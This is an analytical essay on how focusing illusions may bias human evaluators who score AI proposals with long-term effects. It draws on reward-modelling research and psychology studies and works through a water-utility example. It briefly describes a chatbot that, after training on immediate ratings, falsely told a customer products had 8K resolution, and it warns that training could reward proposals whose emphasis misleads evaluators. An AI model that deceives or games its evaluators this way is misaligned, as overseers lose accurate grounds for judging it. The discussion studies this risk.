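# Focusing illusions in people who rate AI plans with long-term consequences

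## What evaluators of AI plans are asked to do, and where attention can mislead them

A focusing illusion occurs when a person judges a whole thing while attending to one part of it and gives that part too much weight. Researchers described the error in studies of happiness, where asking people about one circumstance, such as climate or income, leads them to overstate how much it changes a person's life.

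The error may matter for artificial intelligence too. Developers can train an AI system on people's scores for its proposals, and these people, the evaluators, sometimes have to score a proposal before anyone knows how it will turn out. They then have to judge years of consequences from a short description, and any description emphasizes some consequences over others.

### From a score to a training signal

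Training from human ratings has three steps. Evaluators look at what the system did or proposes to do, and either score it or pick the better of two candidates. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Then an optimisation procedure, usually reinforcement learning, adjusts the system so that its actions earn higher predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a reward model partly because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than any person could rate. For example, an agent can take weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game.

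More recently, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons per task, with another 1,000 held back for validation. They used a larger language model in place of human evaluators. They trained one version by fitting a reward model and optimising against it, and another by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

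The real value of an action affects training only through evaluators' scores. If evaluators share a bias for or against a certain kind of plan, the reward model learns to predict scores that include that bias.

Leike and colleagues base their scheme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. That seems fair for a finished piece of software or a game of Go. But an evaluator who scores a plan in advance has to imagine the outcome, so the assumption is less reassuring in that case.

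### Scores before the outcome and scores after it

Foresight feedback is a rating from an evaluator who does not yet know the outcome. Hindsight feedback comes from an evaluator who has seen the outcome, real or simulated. Liang and colleagues write the difference down formally. They start from the utility *U* that a person gets over some long stretch of time:

*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and γ is a discount factor. Every moment counts equally when γ = 1, and later moments count for less when γ is smaller. The foresight value of an interaction is the expected *U* given what the person believes about the world after reading the AI's output. The hindsight value is the expected *U* given the beliefs in a separate world model, and designers can withhold the AI's output from that model.

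The two values are based on different beliefs but use the same preferences and the same way of adding up consequences. A focusing illusion does not fit neatly into this scheme, because an evaluator can hold true beliefs about every consequence and still give the consequences the wrong weights when adding them up.

*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts much of the current training of agents into three families of methods, and in all three the learning signal comes entirely from quantities that exist only after the agent has acted. This works well when the result arrives quickly, as when a program checks code. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

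AI systems are taking on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can now finish work that takes a human expert about a week, based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Such models can also propose work whose effects last for years, and somebody may have to score those proposals long before the results exist. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of score "approval", meaning the evaluator's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, made without observing its consequences.

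### The water utility

Suppose an AI system proposes that a water utility stop its routine pipe inspections and install sensors instead. The utility saves on crews and vehicles, so the plan gains 10 units of value in year 1. The sensors pick up bursts. They do not pick up the slow wear that inspectors used to find and repair, and the plan loses 1.2 units in each of the next ten years through wear that nobody notices as it happens. If every year counts equally, the plan's true value compared with carrying on as before is

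10 − (10 × 1.2) = 10 − 12 = −2.

The evaluator should reject the plan. The early saving is its salient feature, the part that is easy to notice. The wear on the pipes is a background condition, which the proposal does not stress but the result depends on. An engineer at the utility would agree at once, if asked, that pipes wear out without maintenance, but the subject doesn't come up.

If the evaluator gives the losses half the weight they deserve, the score becomes 10 − 6 = +4, and the evaluator approves the plan. The score turns positive whenever the losses get less than five-sixths of their proper weight, so a fairly small lapse is enough. This example is deliberately close. If the yearly loss were 3 units, the evaluator would have to neglect more than two-thirds of it before approving the plan.

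Waiting to see what happens would not help much for a long while either. The plan's running total is +10 at the end of year 1 and stays above zero until year 10.

### An error of weight

Schkade and Kahneman gave the standard definition of the focusing illusion in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). When people judge a whole object or category while attending to a subset of it, "the attended subset is overweighted relative to the unattended subset". They attribute this to people finding it difficult or impossible to give proper weight to what is in focus and what is in the background at the same time.

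That explanation isn't specific to happiness, though nearly all of their own data were about happiness. They borrowed another example from research on why a car might fail to start. People who estimate the likely causes give more probability to those a list names than to those it leaves under "other".

They added in a footnote that the problem is less severe when the thing in focus really is important. The utility's saving is important, so the evaluator is right to look at it and errs only in giving too little attention to other considerations.

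Psychologists call this error focalism when it occurs in forecasts. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review of research on how people predict feelings, describes it as focusing too much on a single event and too little on everything else that will be going on.

### Ignorance, noise, impatience and deceit

An evaluator can approve the sensor plan for other reasons, and these call for different remedies.

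A focusing illusion differs from ignorance because the evaluator already has the relevant fact but misjudges how much it matters. An evaluator who has never heard of corrosion lacks a fact, and the score should fall once somebody supplies it. In Schkade and Kahneman's California study, respondents correctly anticipated many differences between the regions, especially climate, but misjudged how much those differences matter to a life.

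Other evidence in the same article separates the two errors less clearly. In a survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics have more bad moods than good ones (43% bad, 32% good). Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed the reverse (20% bad, 53% good). Schkade and Kahneman took this as support for a focusing illusion, but a lack of information would produce the same pattern.

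Random errors mostly cancel out when many evaluators' scores are averaged. One tired evaluator may score the plan at −5 and another at +1, but the average over a few hundred evaluators settles near −2. A focusing illusion pushes most evaluators in the same direction because they have all read the same proposal, with the saving at the top, so hiring more of them doesn't reduce the error.

Discounting is the hardest of the four to tell apart from focusing, and it need not be an error. Some people value a unit now more than a unit in ten years. At any discount rate above about 3.5% a year, the ten losses together come to less than the 10 units gained in year 1, and the plan is worth having. The figure of −2 applies only if utility counts all years equally. Nobody could tell from a single favourable score whether the evaluator was impatient or had failed to weigh the wear.

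Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*. They first asked participants how many extra transcription tasks they would do on one workday for a small increase in a restaurant voucher. They repeated the question for each of eight workdays, so the answers captured each person's discounting and dislike of the work. Then they combined all eight days of work and all eight increases into one bargain. Whatever a person's discount rate, the combined bargain should be worth the same amount of work as the eight separate ones. Participants were willing to do 22.4% more tasks per workday for the combined bargain than their separate answers implied, and 88% of them erred in this direction. Noise in the choices could not explain the result.

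The first group had seen the voucher as a single total of €31.30. The same team then showed other participants the same voucher as nine small amounts joined by plus signs, and the excess fell to 7.5%. Since the money and the dates had not changed, attention seems a much more likely explanation for the drop than a difference in time preference.

The voucher came after the work, whereas the utility's gain comes before its losses. In another experiment with money, the team found that the bias can also make people too impatient, depending on when the concentrated payment comes. A separate *Replication Report* reran the main analysis on the original data and confirmed the estimates. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't show how new participants would behave. The original participants were also choosing for themselves, not rating AI plans.

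The remaining distinction is between focusing illusions and deception. Liang and colleagues show a shopping chatbot that, after training on immediate ratings, assured a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who believes this has a false belief because of the chatbot's output. A focusing illusion doesn't require a falsehood, so the sensor proposal could produce one even if every sentence in it were true.

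The distinction is less clear when someone chooses the emphasis on purpose. Schkade and Kahneman mention the politician who announces small initiatives with great fanfare. If proposals that open with a large saving earn higher scores, training could teach an AI system much the same habit, even if its proposals contain no lies.

### When the vivid part is a harm

The salient feature can be a drawback as well as a benefit. For example, a pipe-replacement programme might close the high street and lose 10 units of value in year 1, then gain 1.2 units in each of the next ten years by reducing leaks. The programme is worth +2 units overall, but an evaluator who can think only of the closed street will reject it.

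Some evidence suggests that people overrate harms in this way. In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) asked working women to guess how much of the time people in various circumstances spend in a bad mood. For people with household incomes under $20,000, the average guess was 58%, while women with such incomes reported 32%. For incomes above $100,000, the average guess was 26%, while the reported figure was 20%. The respondents overestimated bad moods in general, so focusing cannot explain the whole gap, but their guesses were much further off for the bad circumstance than for the good one.

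Schkade and Kahneman suspected that people similarly exaggerate the effect of global warming on the well-being of future generations, because they underestimate how much those generations would adapt. Making evaluators more alert to danger would therefore not remove the illusion, and for some plans it would make it worse.

### Four views

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what they imply for training. On Schkade and Kahneman's view, attention will distort judgments of almost any long-term change, including AI plans. A more sceptical view is that the questions cause part of the error, since someone asked about one event may reasonably answer about that event alone. Farquhar and colleagues favour training on evaluators' foresight, even though it is imperfect, because a system that learns only plans people expect to go well has less incentive to find harmful strategies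 that nobody understands. Liang and colleagues would have evaluators give their ratings after seeing the outcomes, simulated if necessary.

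## The case that attention distorts judgments of any long-term change

Schkade and Kahneman wanted to know how accurately people predict the effect of a change in climate on the well-being of future generations, because such predictions may influence how urgent global warming seems and what the public will do about it. Nobody can survey future generations, so they compared two regions with different climates. The Electric Power Research Institute funded the work.

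Schkade and Kahneman argue that satisfaction with life depends on so many things that people will exaggerate the effect of any one they focus on, not only climate. They write, "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." On this view, an evaluator will give too much weight to whatever an AI system's proposal brings to mind, whether the proposal concerns water pipes or school timetables.

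### California and the Midwest

Survey firms recruited 1,993 undergraduates, about 500 each from the University of Michigan, Ohio State University and the Los Angeles and Irvine campuses of the University of California. Schkade and Kahneman randomly assigned each student to rate either their own life or the life of a student with the same values and interests at one of the other universities. Students rated life overall, then eleven aspects of it, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather, on a scale from −5 to +5. They also rated how important each aspect was to the person's well-being, from 1 to 5.

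The table shows how much higher ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjusting for demographic differences. A minus sign means ratings were higher for the Midwest.

| | Students rating themselves | Midwesterners rating others | Californians rating others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
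| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their own lives, yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Californians liked their winters much more than Midwesterners liked theirs, by 4.03 points, and Midwesterners guessed the gap was 4.42 points, but this difference did not show up in satisfaction with life as a whole.

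Other rows look more like mistakes of fact. Both groups thought that students in the Midwest would be more satisfied with their safety, but the reverse was true. They also expected a large Californian advantage in cultural opportunities, which residents did not report. Schkade and Kahneman count this as another case of focusing. Los Angeles has more to offer than Columbus, Ohio, but students in Los Angeles may only take advantage of it when relatives visit.

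The error in predicted life satisfaction is modest. Individual predictions had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a gap of 0.57 or 0.64 points is roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation. An average shift of that size could reverse the verdict on a borderline plan, but most verdicts would stay the same.

Two further results suggest that attention was responsible. Students rated climate as more important to well-being when thinking about someone in the other region (3.28) than when thinking about someone in their own (3.06). Their ratings of the importance of everything else did not fall to compensate.

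The other result comes from a mediation analysis, which checks whether one judgment can statistically account for another. If students expected Californians to be happier because of the climate, the effect of region on predicted happiness should disappear once a regression includes predicted satisfaction with the climate. The F statistic, which measures how far an effect stands out from chance variation, was 26.6 for region on its own. Adding winter weather cut it to 0.2 and adding cultural opportunities cut it to 0.1, while adding job prospects cut it only to 9.9.

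Such an analysis cannot show which judgment came first. Students rated life overall before they rated its aspects, so a student who already thought Californians were happier could have raised the other ratings to match. Schkade and Kahneman accept that a halo effect may have influenced some answers. It cannot have influenced all of them in the same way, since both groups rated California lower on safety.

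The researchers' one open attempt to direct students' attention to climate had no effect. They told half the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and the rest that it was about the well-being of students across the country. They concluded that people don't think about climate when they rate their own lives, even after a mild prompt. The illusion appeared when students compared two regions, but naming a topic was not enough to produce it. This suggests that the comparison a proposal invites may affect evaluators more than the subjects it mentions.

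### Living with a change and imagining it

Schkade and Kahneman argue that the error arises because the person judging a circumstance and the person living with it attend to different things. Students in the Midwest still minded their winters and were far less satisfied with them than Californians were with theirs. But a student in Ohio who considers how life is going thinks about more central matters, while someone in California who imagines life in Ohio thinks about the snow.

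They explain the well-known findings on paraplegics and lottery winners in the same way. After a while, both groups spend much of their time thinking about other things, such as food or gossip, while an observer imagining their lives thinks about the wheelchair or the money. They cite a 1982 dissertation by Silver, who found that paraplegics' feelings were already mostly positive a few weeks after their accidents, and they ran their own survey about paraplegics to test this explanation.

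They add that people tend to judge changes rather than lasting states. Someone who wants to know what it is like to be a paraplegic may imagine becoming one, and so judge the decades that follow by the first weeks. People who rate the water utility's sensor plan could make a similar mistake. Stopping the inspections is an event that saves money, while wear on the pipes builds up gradually, with no event to picture.

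Loewenstein and Frederick (1997) studied a time span closer to that of long-term AI plans. In their study, as Schkade and Kahneman report it, one group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group judged how matched changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected future changes to matter much more than the second group thought past changes had. A focusing illusion could explain this, but so could people forgetting how much a change once bothered them.

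Another piece of evidence has held up badly. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −.12 among 60 students who got the happiness question first and .66 among another 60 who got the dating question first. (Schkade and Kahneman give the lower figure as .12, and a later article by Kahneman and colleagues, quoted on the economics site Econlib, gives −.012. None of these would differ reliably from zero.) Schkade and Kahneman took the difference to mean that merely thinking about dating makes it seem to dominate one's happiness.

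Even in the original experiment, attention alone did not determine how much dating counted. Another 60 students also answered the dating question first, but a short introduction presented the two questions as a pair, and the correlation was only .15.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) later repeated a related experiment that asked about satisfaction with one's relationship instead of the number of dates. The original, with 100 participants, had found correlations of .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. With 7,460 participants, the correlations were .38 and .44, a small difference in the opposite direction. Both were .41 among the 470 people who did this task before any other, which suggests that interference from earlier tasks does not explain the result. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, also cites a 2005 meta-analysis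 by Schimmack and Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only small and inconsistent effects on answers about well-being.

The case should therefore not rely on the figure of .66. The California study doesn't depend on that figure, because the errors it found were in predictions about other people's lives, which can be checked against the residents' own ratings.

### A model in which large differences attract attention

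Pipes wear out whether or not anyone is thinking about them, so the part of the explanation about how people live with their circumstances doesn't apply to the utility's accounts. The part about the person judging may still apply. *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Kőszegi and Szeidl, 2013) expresses that part mathematically.

In their model, every option has several attributes. For choices over time, each date is an attribute. The true value of an option *c* is the sum of its values on all the attributes:

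*U*(*c*) = Σ *u*ₖ(*c*ₖ)

People, however, choose as if they were maximising a weighted sum:

*Ũ*(*c*) = Σ *g*(Δₖ) × *u*ₖ(*c*ₖ)

Here Δₖ is the range of attribute *k*, the difference between the best and worst available options on that attribute. The function *g* increases with the range, so people give more weight to attributes on which their options differ more. The weights affect only the choice, and people afterwards get the true value of the option they chose.

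The evaluator at the water utility chooses between the sensor plan and carrying on as before, which is worth 0 in every year. The range is therefore 10 for year 1 and 1.2 for each of the ten years after it. If *g* is the square root, the two sides of the plan count as follows:

early gain: √10 × 10 ≈ 31.6

ten losses: 10 × √1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 13.1

The plan scores 31.6 − 13.1 = +18.5, although its true value is −2. The weights stretch the scale, so the score's size means little, but its sign is wrong. Each unit of loss gets about 35% of the weight of a unit of gain. The evaluator would approve the plan until the yearly loss passed 2.15 units, when its true value would be −11.5.

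The evaluator makes this error because the losses are spread out. If the wear led to a single repair bill of 12 units in one later year, that bill would count as √12 × 12 ≈ 41.6, and the evaluator would reject the plan. Kőszegi and Szeidl prove that people choose correctly between two options whose advantages are equally concentrated, whatever the exact form of *g*, because the extra weight then goes to the side that is already larger. They call the error in other cases a bias toward concentration. One of their examples is a shopper who would rather pay $39 a month for 24 months, $936 in all, than $899 at once.

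Harm can be spread over people as well as years. In another of their examples, a taxpayer can evade $80 in tax, which costs 1,000 other people 10 cents each. The total harm is $100, but no single person's loss is large enough to attract attention, even from a taxpayer who cares about others. An evaluator might similarly overlook the total harm from an AI plan that slightly worsened a service for everyone in a city.

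The model also predicts that people will judge a series of decisions differently from each decision on its own. Kőszegi and Szeidl describe a person for whom each workout causes 80 units of discomfort today and brings 1 unit of health in each of 100 later periods. Every workout is worth doing, but on any given day the discomfort stands out and the person may skip it. When the person considers 100 workouts together, the health benefits add up to 100 units in each later period, and the person commits to all of them.

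The same applies to the utility. Suppose it has ten districts and could switch one of them to sensors each year. With the square-root weights, an evaluator who considers the districts one at a time approves every switch. But the wear from all the switches accumulates to 12 units in year 11. If the evaluator judges them as a single programme and nets gains against losses within each year, the good years count for 122 and the bad years for 188, so the evaluator rejects the programme. People who score an AI system's actions one by one don't see the losses accumulate.

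When they published the model, Kőszegi and Szeidl knew of no direct evidence for its details, but they cited a study of university housing by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003). First-year students expected their happiness to depend on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and not on social life, which varied little. The happiness of students who had lived there did not follow this pattern.

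Kőszegi and Szeidl also used smoking as evidence. Smokers respond noticeably to price: on one estimate, a 10% increase reduces smoking by about 6%. The health risk costs a smoker far more than the cigarettes do, perhaps $100 a pack. If smokers weighed that cost as a standard model of impatience implies, a 5% fall in the risk of death should increase smoking by 30%, which Kőszegi and Szeidl found implausible. They suggested that smokers give the health risk too little weight because they pay for cigarettes all at once, while the harm to their health is spread in small amounts over many years. That is possible, but smokers may also doubt the risks or not know about them.

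### Testing the model with overtime and money

The experiments by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues are more direct. People accepted 22.4% more work for a single large voucher, but this figure understates the effect because the team measured it against a whole day's work, including the 115 to 143 transcription tasks that participants had to do anyway.

Counting only the overtime, participants were willing to do an average of 38 extra tasks a day when asked about one day at a time, and about 76 a day when asked about all eight days together. Of the 100 participants, 27 reached the top of the scale, and the figure of 76 relies partly on their hypothetical answers about how much further they would go. Without those answers, it is still 70. The choices on the scale could have real consequences, since the team picked three people from each session to carry out the work.

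These averages allow a rough estimate of the bias. If every extra task is equally unpleasant, participants gave a unit of work about half the weight they gave a unit of benefit from the voucher. That is well below the five-sixths at which the verdict on the sensor plan changes. The proportions are also similar in the two cases, since the voucher was worth about eight days of overtime and the utility's saving is about eight times one year's loss.

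If *g* is a power of the range, the averages imply an exponent of about 0.49, very close to a square root. If people find later tasks more tiring than earlier ones, the exponent would be higher. The smaller excess of 7.5%, for the voucher displayed as a sum, implies an exponent of roughly 0.16. The evaluator approves the sensor plan at any exponent above about 0.09. These estimates are rough because they rely on treating 100 people as one average person choosing for himself or herself. Still, the distortion in the worked example is about as large as the one in the laboratory.

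One alternative explanation the team checked is that participants may have grown more willing to work by the final question. A control group answered one of the single-day questions a second time instead, and accepted 2.3% less work than before. In another version, participants worked for a charitable donation rather than a restaurant meal, and the excess was 13.5%. This is some evidence that the bias extends to benefits for other people, which is closer to an evaluator's position.

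Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 185 people divided a sum of money between an earlier and a later payment and earned interest on what they left for later. In some rounds, one of the payments arrived in two, four or eight instalments. No instalment came later than the single payment it replaced, so splitting a payment should have made it at least as attractive.

Participants found a payment less attractive when it came in instalments. They left 5.7 percentage points less of the money for later when the later payment was split up, and 6.8 points more when the earlier payment was. The first case resembles the sensor plan, where something concentrated now is weighed against something spread thinly over later years. The bias also grew with the number of instalments, from 3.7 points for two to 6.6 for four and 8.1 for eight, as the model predicts.

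Part of the effect came from how the payments were written. A separate group of 189 people saw payments written as sums of smaller amounts but arriving on a single day, and they still favoured the undivided payments by 2.6 points.

The results count against a rival theory of relative thinking by Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, which starts from the opposite assumption and predicts a bias toward spread-out advantages. But the results don't support the focusing model alone, because they are also broadly consistent with theories in which people notice differences for other reasons. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues point out, though, that those theories do not always predict a bias toward concentration. In Rubinstein's theory, for example, a difference attracts more attention the more often it is repeated, so ten years of losses could weigh more heavily than they should.

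### Where the model runs out

The model has no rule for what counts as an attribute. Kőszegi and Szeidl treat each date as one because it seems natural, but admit that a seller can encourage buyers to think in other units, for instance by describing $39 a month as $1.28 a day. If the evaluator thinks about the sensor plan in months instead of years, and the saving arrives evenly over the first year, the gain and the losses shrink by the same factor, so the gain still counts 2.4 times as much as the losses. But a proposal could give the saving as a yearly total and the wear as a monthly figure. If the evaluator accepted both units, the gain would count for 31.6 and the losses for only 3.8. There must be some limit to this, and Kőszegi and Szeidl doubt that a price of 0.09 cents a minute would persuade anyone.

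The predictions also depend on which options the evaluator has in mind. Suppose two sensor plans both save 10 units in year 1 but cause different amounts of wear. Because the savings are equal, the evaluator attends only to the wear. The evaluator will rank the plans correctly but may still be wrong to want either. When an evaluator scores a single plan, there is no explicit alternative, so one must be specified before the model can make a prediction.

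The model does not explain all impatience. In a one-off choice between a smaller benefit today and a larger one next week, both benefits are equally concentrated, so the model predicts no impatience beyond a person's real preferences, but laboratory studies have found some. Kőszegi and Szeidl accept that a complete theory of choice over time would also need something like the standard account of impatience.

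Risk is a more serious gap for anyone judging AI plans, because the worst effects of those plans may be unlikely. If the sensor plan also created a 1% chance each year of a burst main, with a loss of 100 units, the expected loss would be 1 unit a year. If the evaluator thinks in expected losses, the range is 1, the square-root weight is 1, and the risk counts for very little beside the early saving. If the evaluator pictures the burst itself, the range is 100, the weight is 10, and the same risk counts ten times as much. Kőszegi and Szeidl think people picture particular outcomes when a problem spells out the possibilities, as a lottery does, and think in expected values when it doesn't, as with smoking a cigarette. They left combining the two in one model to later research.

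## The case that the error is partly an artefact of the question asked

An evaluator who gives the sensor plan a high score may have weighed its effects badly, or may have answered a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Psychologists have argued about a similar possibility since at least 2000, because much of the evidence for focalism comes from studies in which people predict their own feelings, and most of those studies rely on the same pair of questions.

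In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as an election result, and to predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days after it. After the event, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. The predictions are usually more extreme than the later reports. Psychologists call this gap the impact bias and often attribute it to focalism.

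Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that many participants misread the question "how happy will you feel?" Someone who has just imagined an election victory may take it to mean "how happy will you feel about the victory?" That person's prediction could be correct and still be scored as an error, because researchers compare it with a later report of general mood.

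A person who misreads a question about their general mood may correctly answer a different question, whereas a person who shows focalism understands the question but answers it wrongly because they expect the event to dominate their mood. Levine and colleagues accept that focalism exists, but argue that misreading makes it look larger than it is.

A person's feelings about an event can be very different from their general mood. In one study, people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their day-to-day feelings were much the same a few months after the attacks as a few months before. But when researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

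### An election and an exam

Levine and colleagues questioned 439 students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and analysed the answers of the 394 who clearly preferred one candidate. They asked half to predict how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half to predict how happy they would feel about his being elected. One to three days after Obama's victory, they again split students at random, asking some how happy they felt in general and others how happy they felt about the result.

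The wording of the first question, about general happiness or about Obama's victory, made almost no difference to people's predictions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the victory, while John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. The wording of the later question, however, made a large difference. The table gives the errors as Hedges's *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between prediction and experience.

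| Later question | Obama supporters | McCain supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | Less happy than predicted (0.48) | Happier than predicted (1.44) |
| Happiness about the result | Slightly happier than predicted (0.17) | No reliable difference (0.05) |

Predictions also correlated more strongly with later feelings about the result (.89) than with later feelings in general (.30). The .89 is less impressive than it looks because it combines both candidates' supporters. Obama's supporters expected to be happy about his victory and McCain's did not, and this difference alone would produce a strong correlation.

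To check directly whether people misread the question, the team asked another 200 students to predict their feelings after the 2012 election and then explain how they had understood the question. Of those given the general question, 75% said it was about how they would feel when the result came to mind, not how they would feel most of the day. These students also predicted more happiness than those who had read it as intended (7.74 against 7.04). The options may have encouraged this answer a little, since the option about the election repeated more words from the original question.

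The team then tried clarifying the question. They asked 181 psychology students to predict how happy they would feel in general in the week after receiving an exam grade. About half first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. People assume they won't be asked the same thing twice, so these students were more likely to realise that the general question was about something other than the grade. Neither extra question reminded them of anything else in their lives.

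Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those asked the usual question had predicted a happiness of 4.42 if this happened, but later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those asked the clarified question had predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03, so their error was two-thirds smaller, at 0.63. About three-quarters of that difference came from better predictions. The rest came from the second group's slightly lower happiness afterwards, which may have been chance.

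A follow-up with 163 students gives some reason to doubt this explanation. The extra questions cut misreading from 63% to 39% and raised predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points. But a mediation analysis attributed only 0.14 of those points to the change in how students said they understood the question. Perhaps students can't report very accurately how they read a question. The extra questions may also have done more than clarify, for instance by prompting students to notice that a bad grade need not mean a bad week.

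### The dispute over other studies

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The table shows the average overestimate, again as Hedges's *g*, grouped by what researchers later asked and when they asked it.

| Later question | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

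Only the 0.80 figure differed reliably from zero. However, the 0.37 comes from only seven studies. Five found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80, and two found underestimates. This is weak evidence that people can accurately predict their feelings about an event after a delay.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, argued that the team had left out many contrary studies, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50. They also suggested that focalism could explain the misreading, since people who expect an event to matter a lot may assume the question is about that event.

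In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without a consistent rule, and that general questions asked after a delay still produced the largest errors under most of the proposed corrections.

Part of the disagreement was over whether a couple of minutes counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues showed people a summary of a newspaper story in which a child dies, and asked them to predict how bad the full story would make them feel. The average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. Others read the full story and reported 4.33 if asked immediately, 3.41 after a few questions about the quality of the writing, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. The team concluded that even a brief distraction can make an accurate prediction look like an overestimate. But the result also shows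 how quickly people's attention moves on, something Schkade and Kahneman think people forget when they imagine someone else's life.

The team also found little sign that focalism caused the misreading. Students who considered the election more important were not reliably more likely to misread the question about it. Students who got the clarified exam question expected to think about their grade roughly as much as the others did.

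A separate experiment suggests that the two errors are related but distinct. Levine and colleagues asked people to imagine a fatal accident at a space station. People who expected to think about the accident more made more extreme predictions, as did people who misread the question, and the two effects were independent. But when people first wrote about what else they would be doing on a typical day, the share who read the question correctly rose from 56% to 68%, so thinking about other things seems to reduce misreading too.

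### Predictions with clearer questions

The most useful later evidence comes from Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*. They asked people separately how strong their feelings about an event would be, how often they would have those feelings and how the event would affect their mood. The participants were 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 people in the United States before the 2016 presidential election.

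People predicted the strength of their feelings well, overestimating it by 0.36 points out of 9 for the exam and by 0.04 for the election. They were less accurate about how often they would have those feelings, and they overestimated the effect on their mood, even though the questions were now explicit.

For the election, participants predicted what share of a day they would spend in a happy mood, or in an angry or scared mood, depending on how they viewed a Trump victory. They overestimated this share by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and by about 18 points three weeks later. People who overestimated how often they would think about the election also tended to overestimate how often they would have feelings about it. This looks like focalism, and misreading the question is an unlikely explanation.

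Later authors disagree about how much weight to give the criticism. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, call the overestimation of emotional intensity robust but acknowledge problems with the methods behind the finding. Coleman likewise accepts the biases and lists differences in measurement as a limitation. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* calls the status of the impact bias "debated" and doesn't take a side, while *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (2024) presents the bias as well documented.

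The evidence suggests that the usual procedure exaggerates the error, perhaps by a lot, but that people overestimate how much of their lives an event will take up even when the question is clear.

### Dialysis patients' moods

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) had already reported a large error using questions that are hard to misread. Haemodialysis treats kidney failure by filtering the patient's blood through a machine, usually three times a week for about three hours. The study compared 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

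Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times during the day, and they rated how they had been feeling just before, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients gave an average of 39 answers each.

The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, meaning they expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on balance.

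The healthy people made this prediction by estimating what percentage of the time they would spend at each of five mood levels. Someone dividing up a whole week this way is unlikely to be describing only the moments spent thinking about kidney disease. The researchers' description also did not make dialysis sound worse than it was, since patients who read it predicted a mood of 0.63, close to their actual average. The healthy people underestimated their own usual mood by only 0.16 points, compared with 1.08 points for the patients' mood.

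The meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues lists this study with an error of 0.15. This figure cannot refer to healthy people's predictions about dialysis, which were wrong by 1.7 standard deviations. It may refer to how well participants judged their own moods. Either way, the average of 0.80 doesn't reflect the study's most striking result.

The study is better evidence that the error is real than that focusing causes it. Riis and colleagues think healthy people mainly fail to foresee how well patients adapt, and they cite earlier work suggesting that a focusing illusion is a less plausible cause. Even the patients seemed unaware of how much they had adapted. They guessed that their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy people's actual 0.83.

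### Does the criticism apply to California?

Levine and colleagues left Schkade and Kahneman's California study out of their meta-analysis because it did not report both predicted and experienced emotion. Their criticism also doesn't fit the study very well, because all the students answered the same question about life as a whole, either for themselves or for someone else, and the question didn't ask them to imagine an event first.

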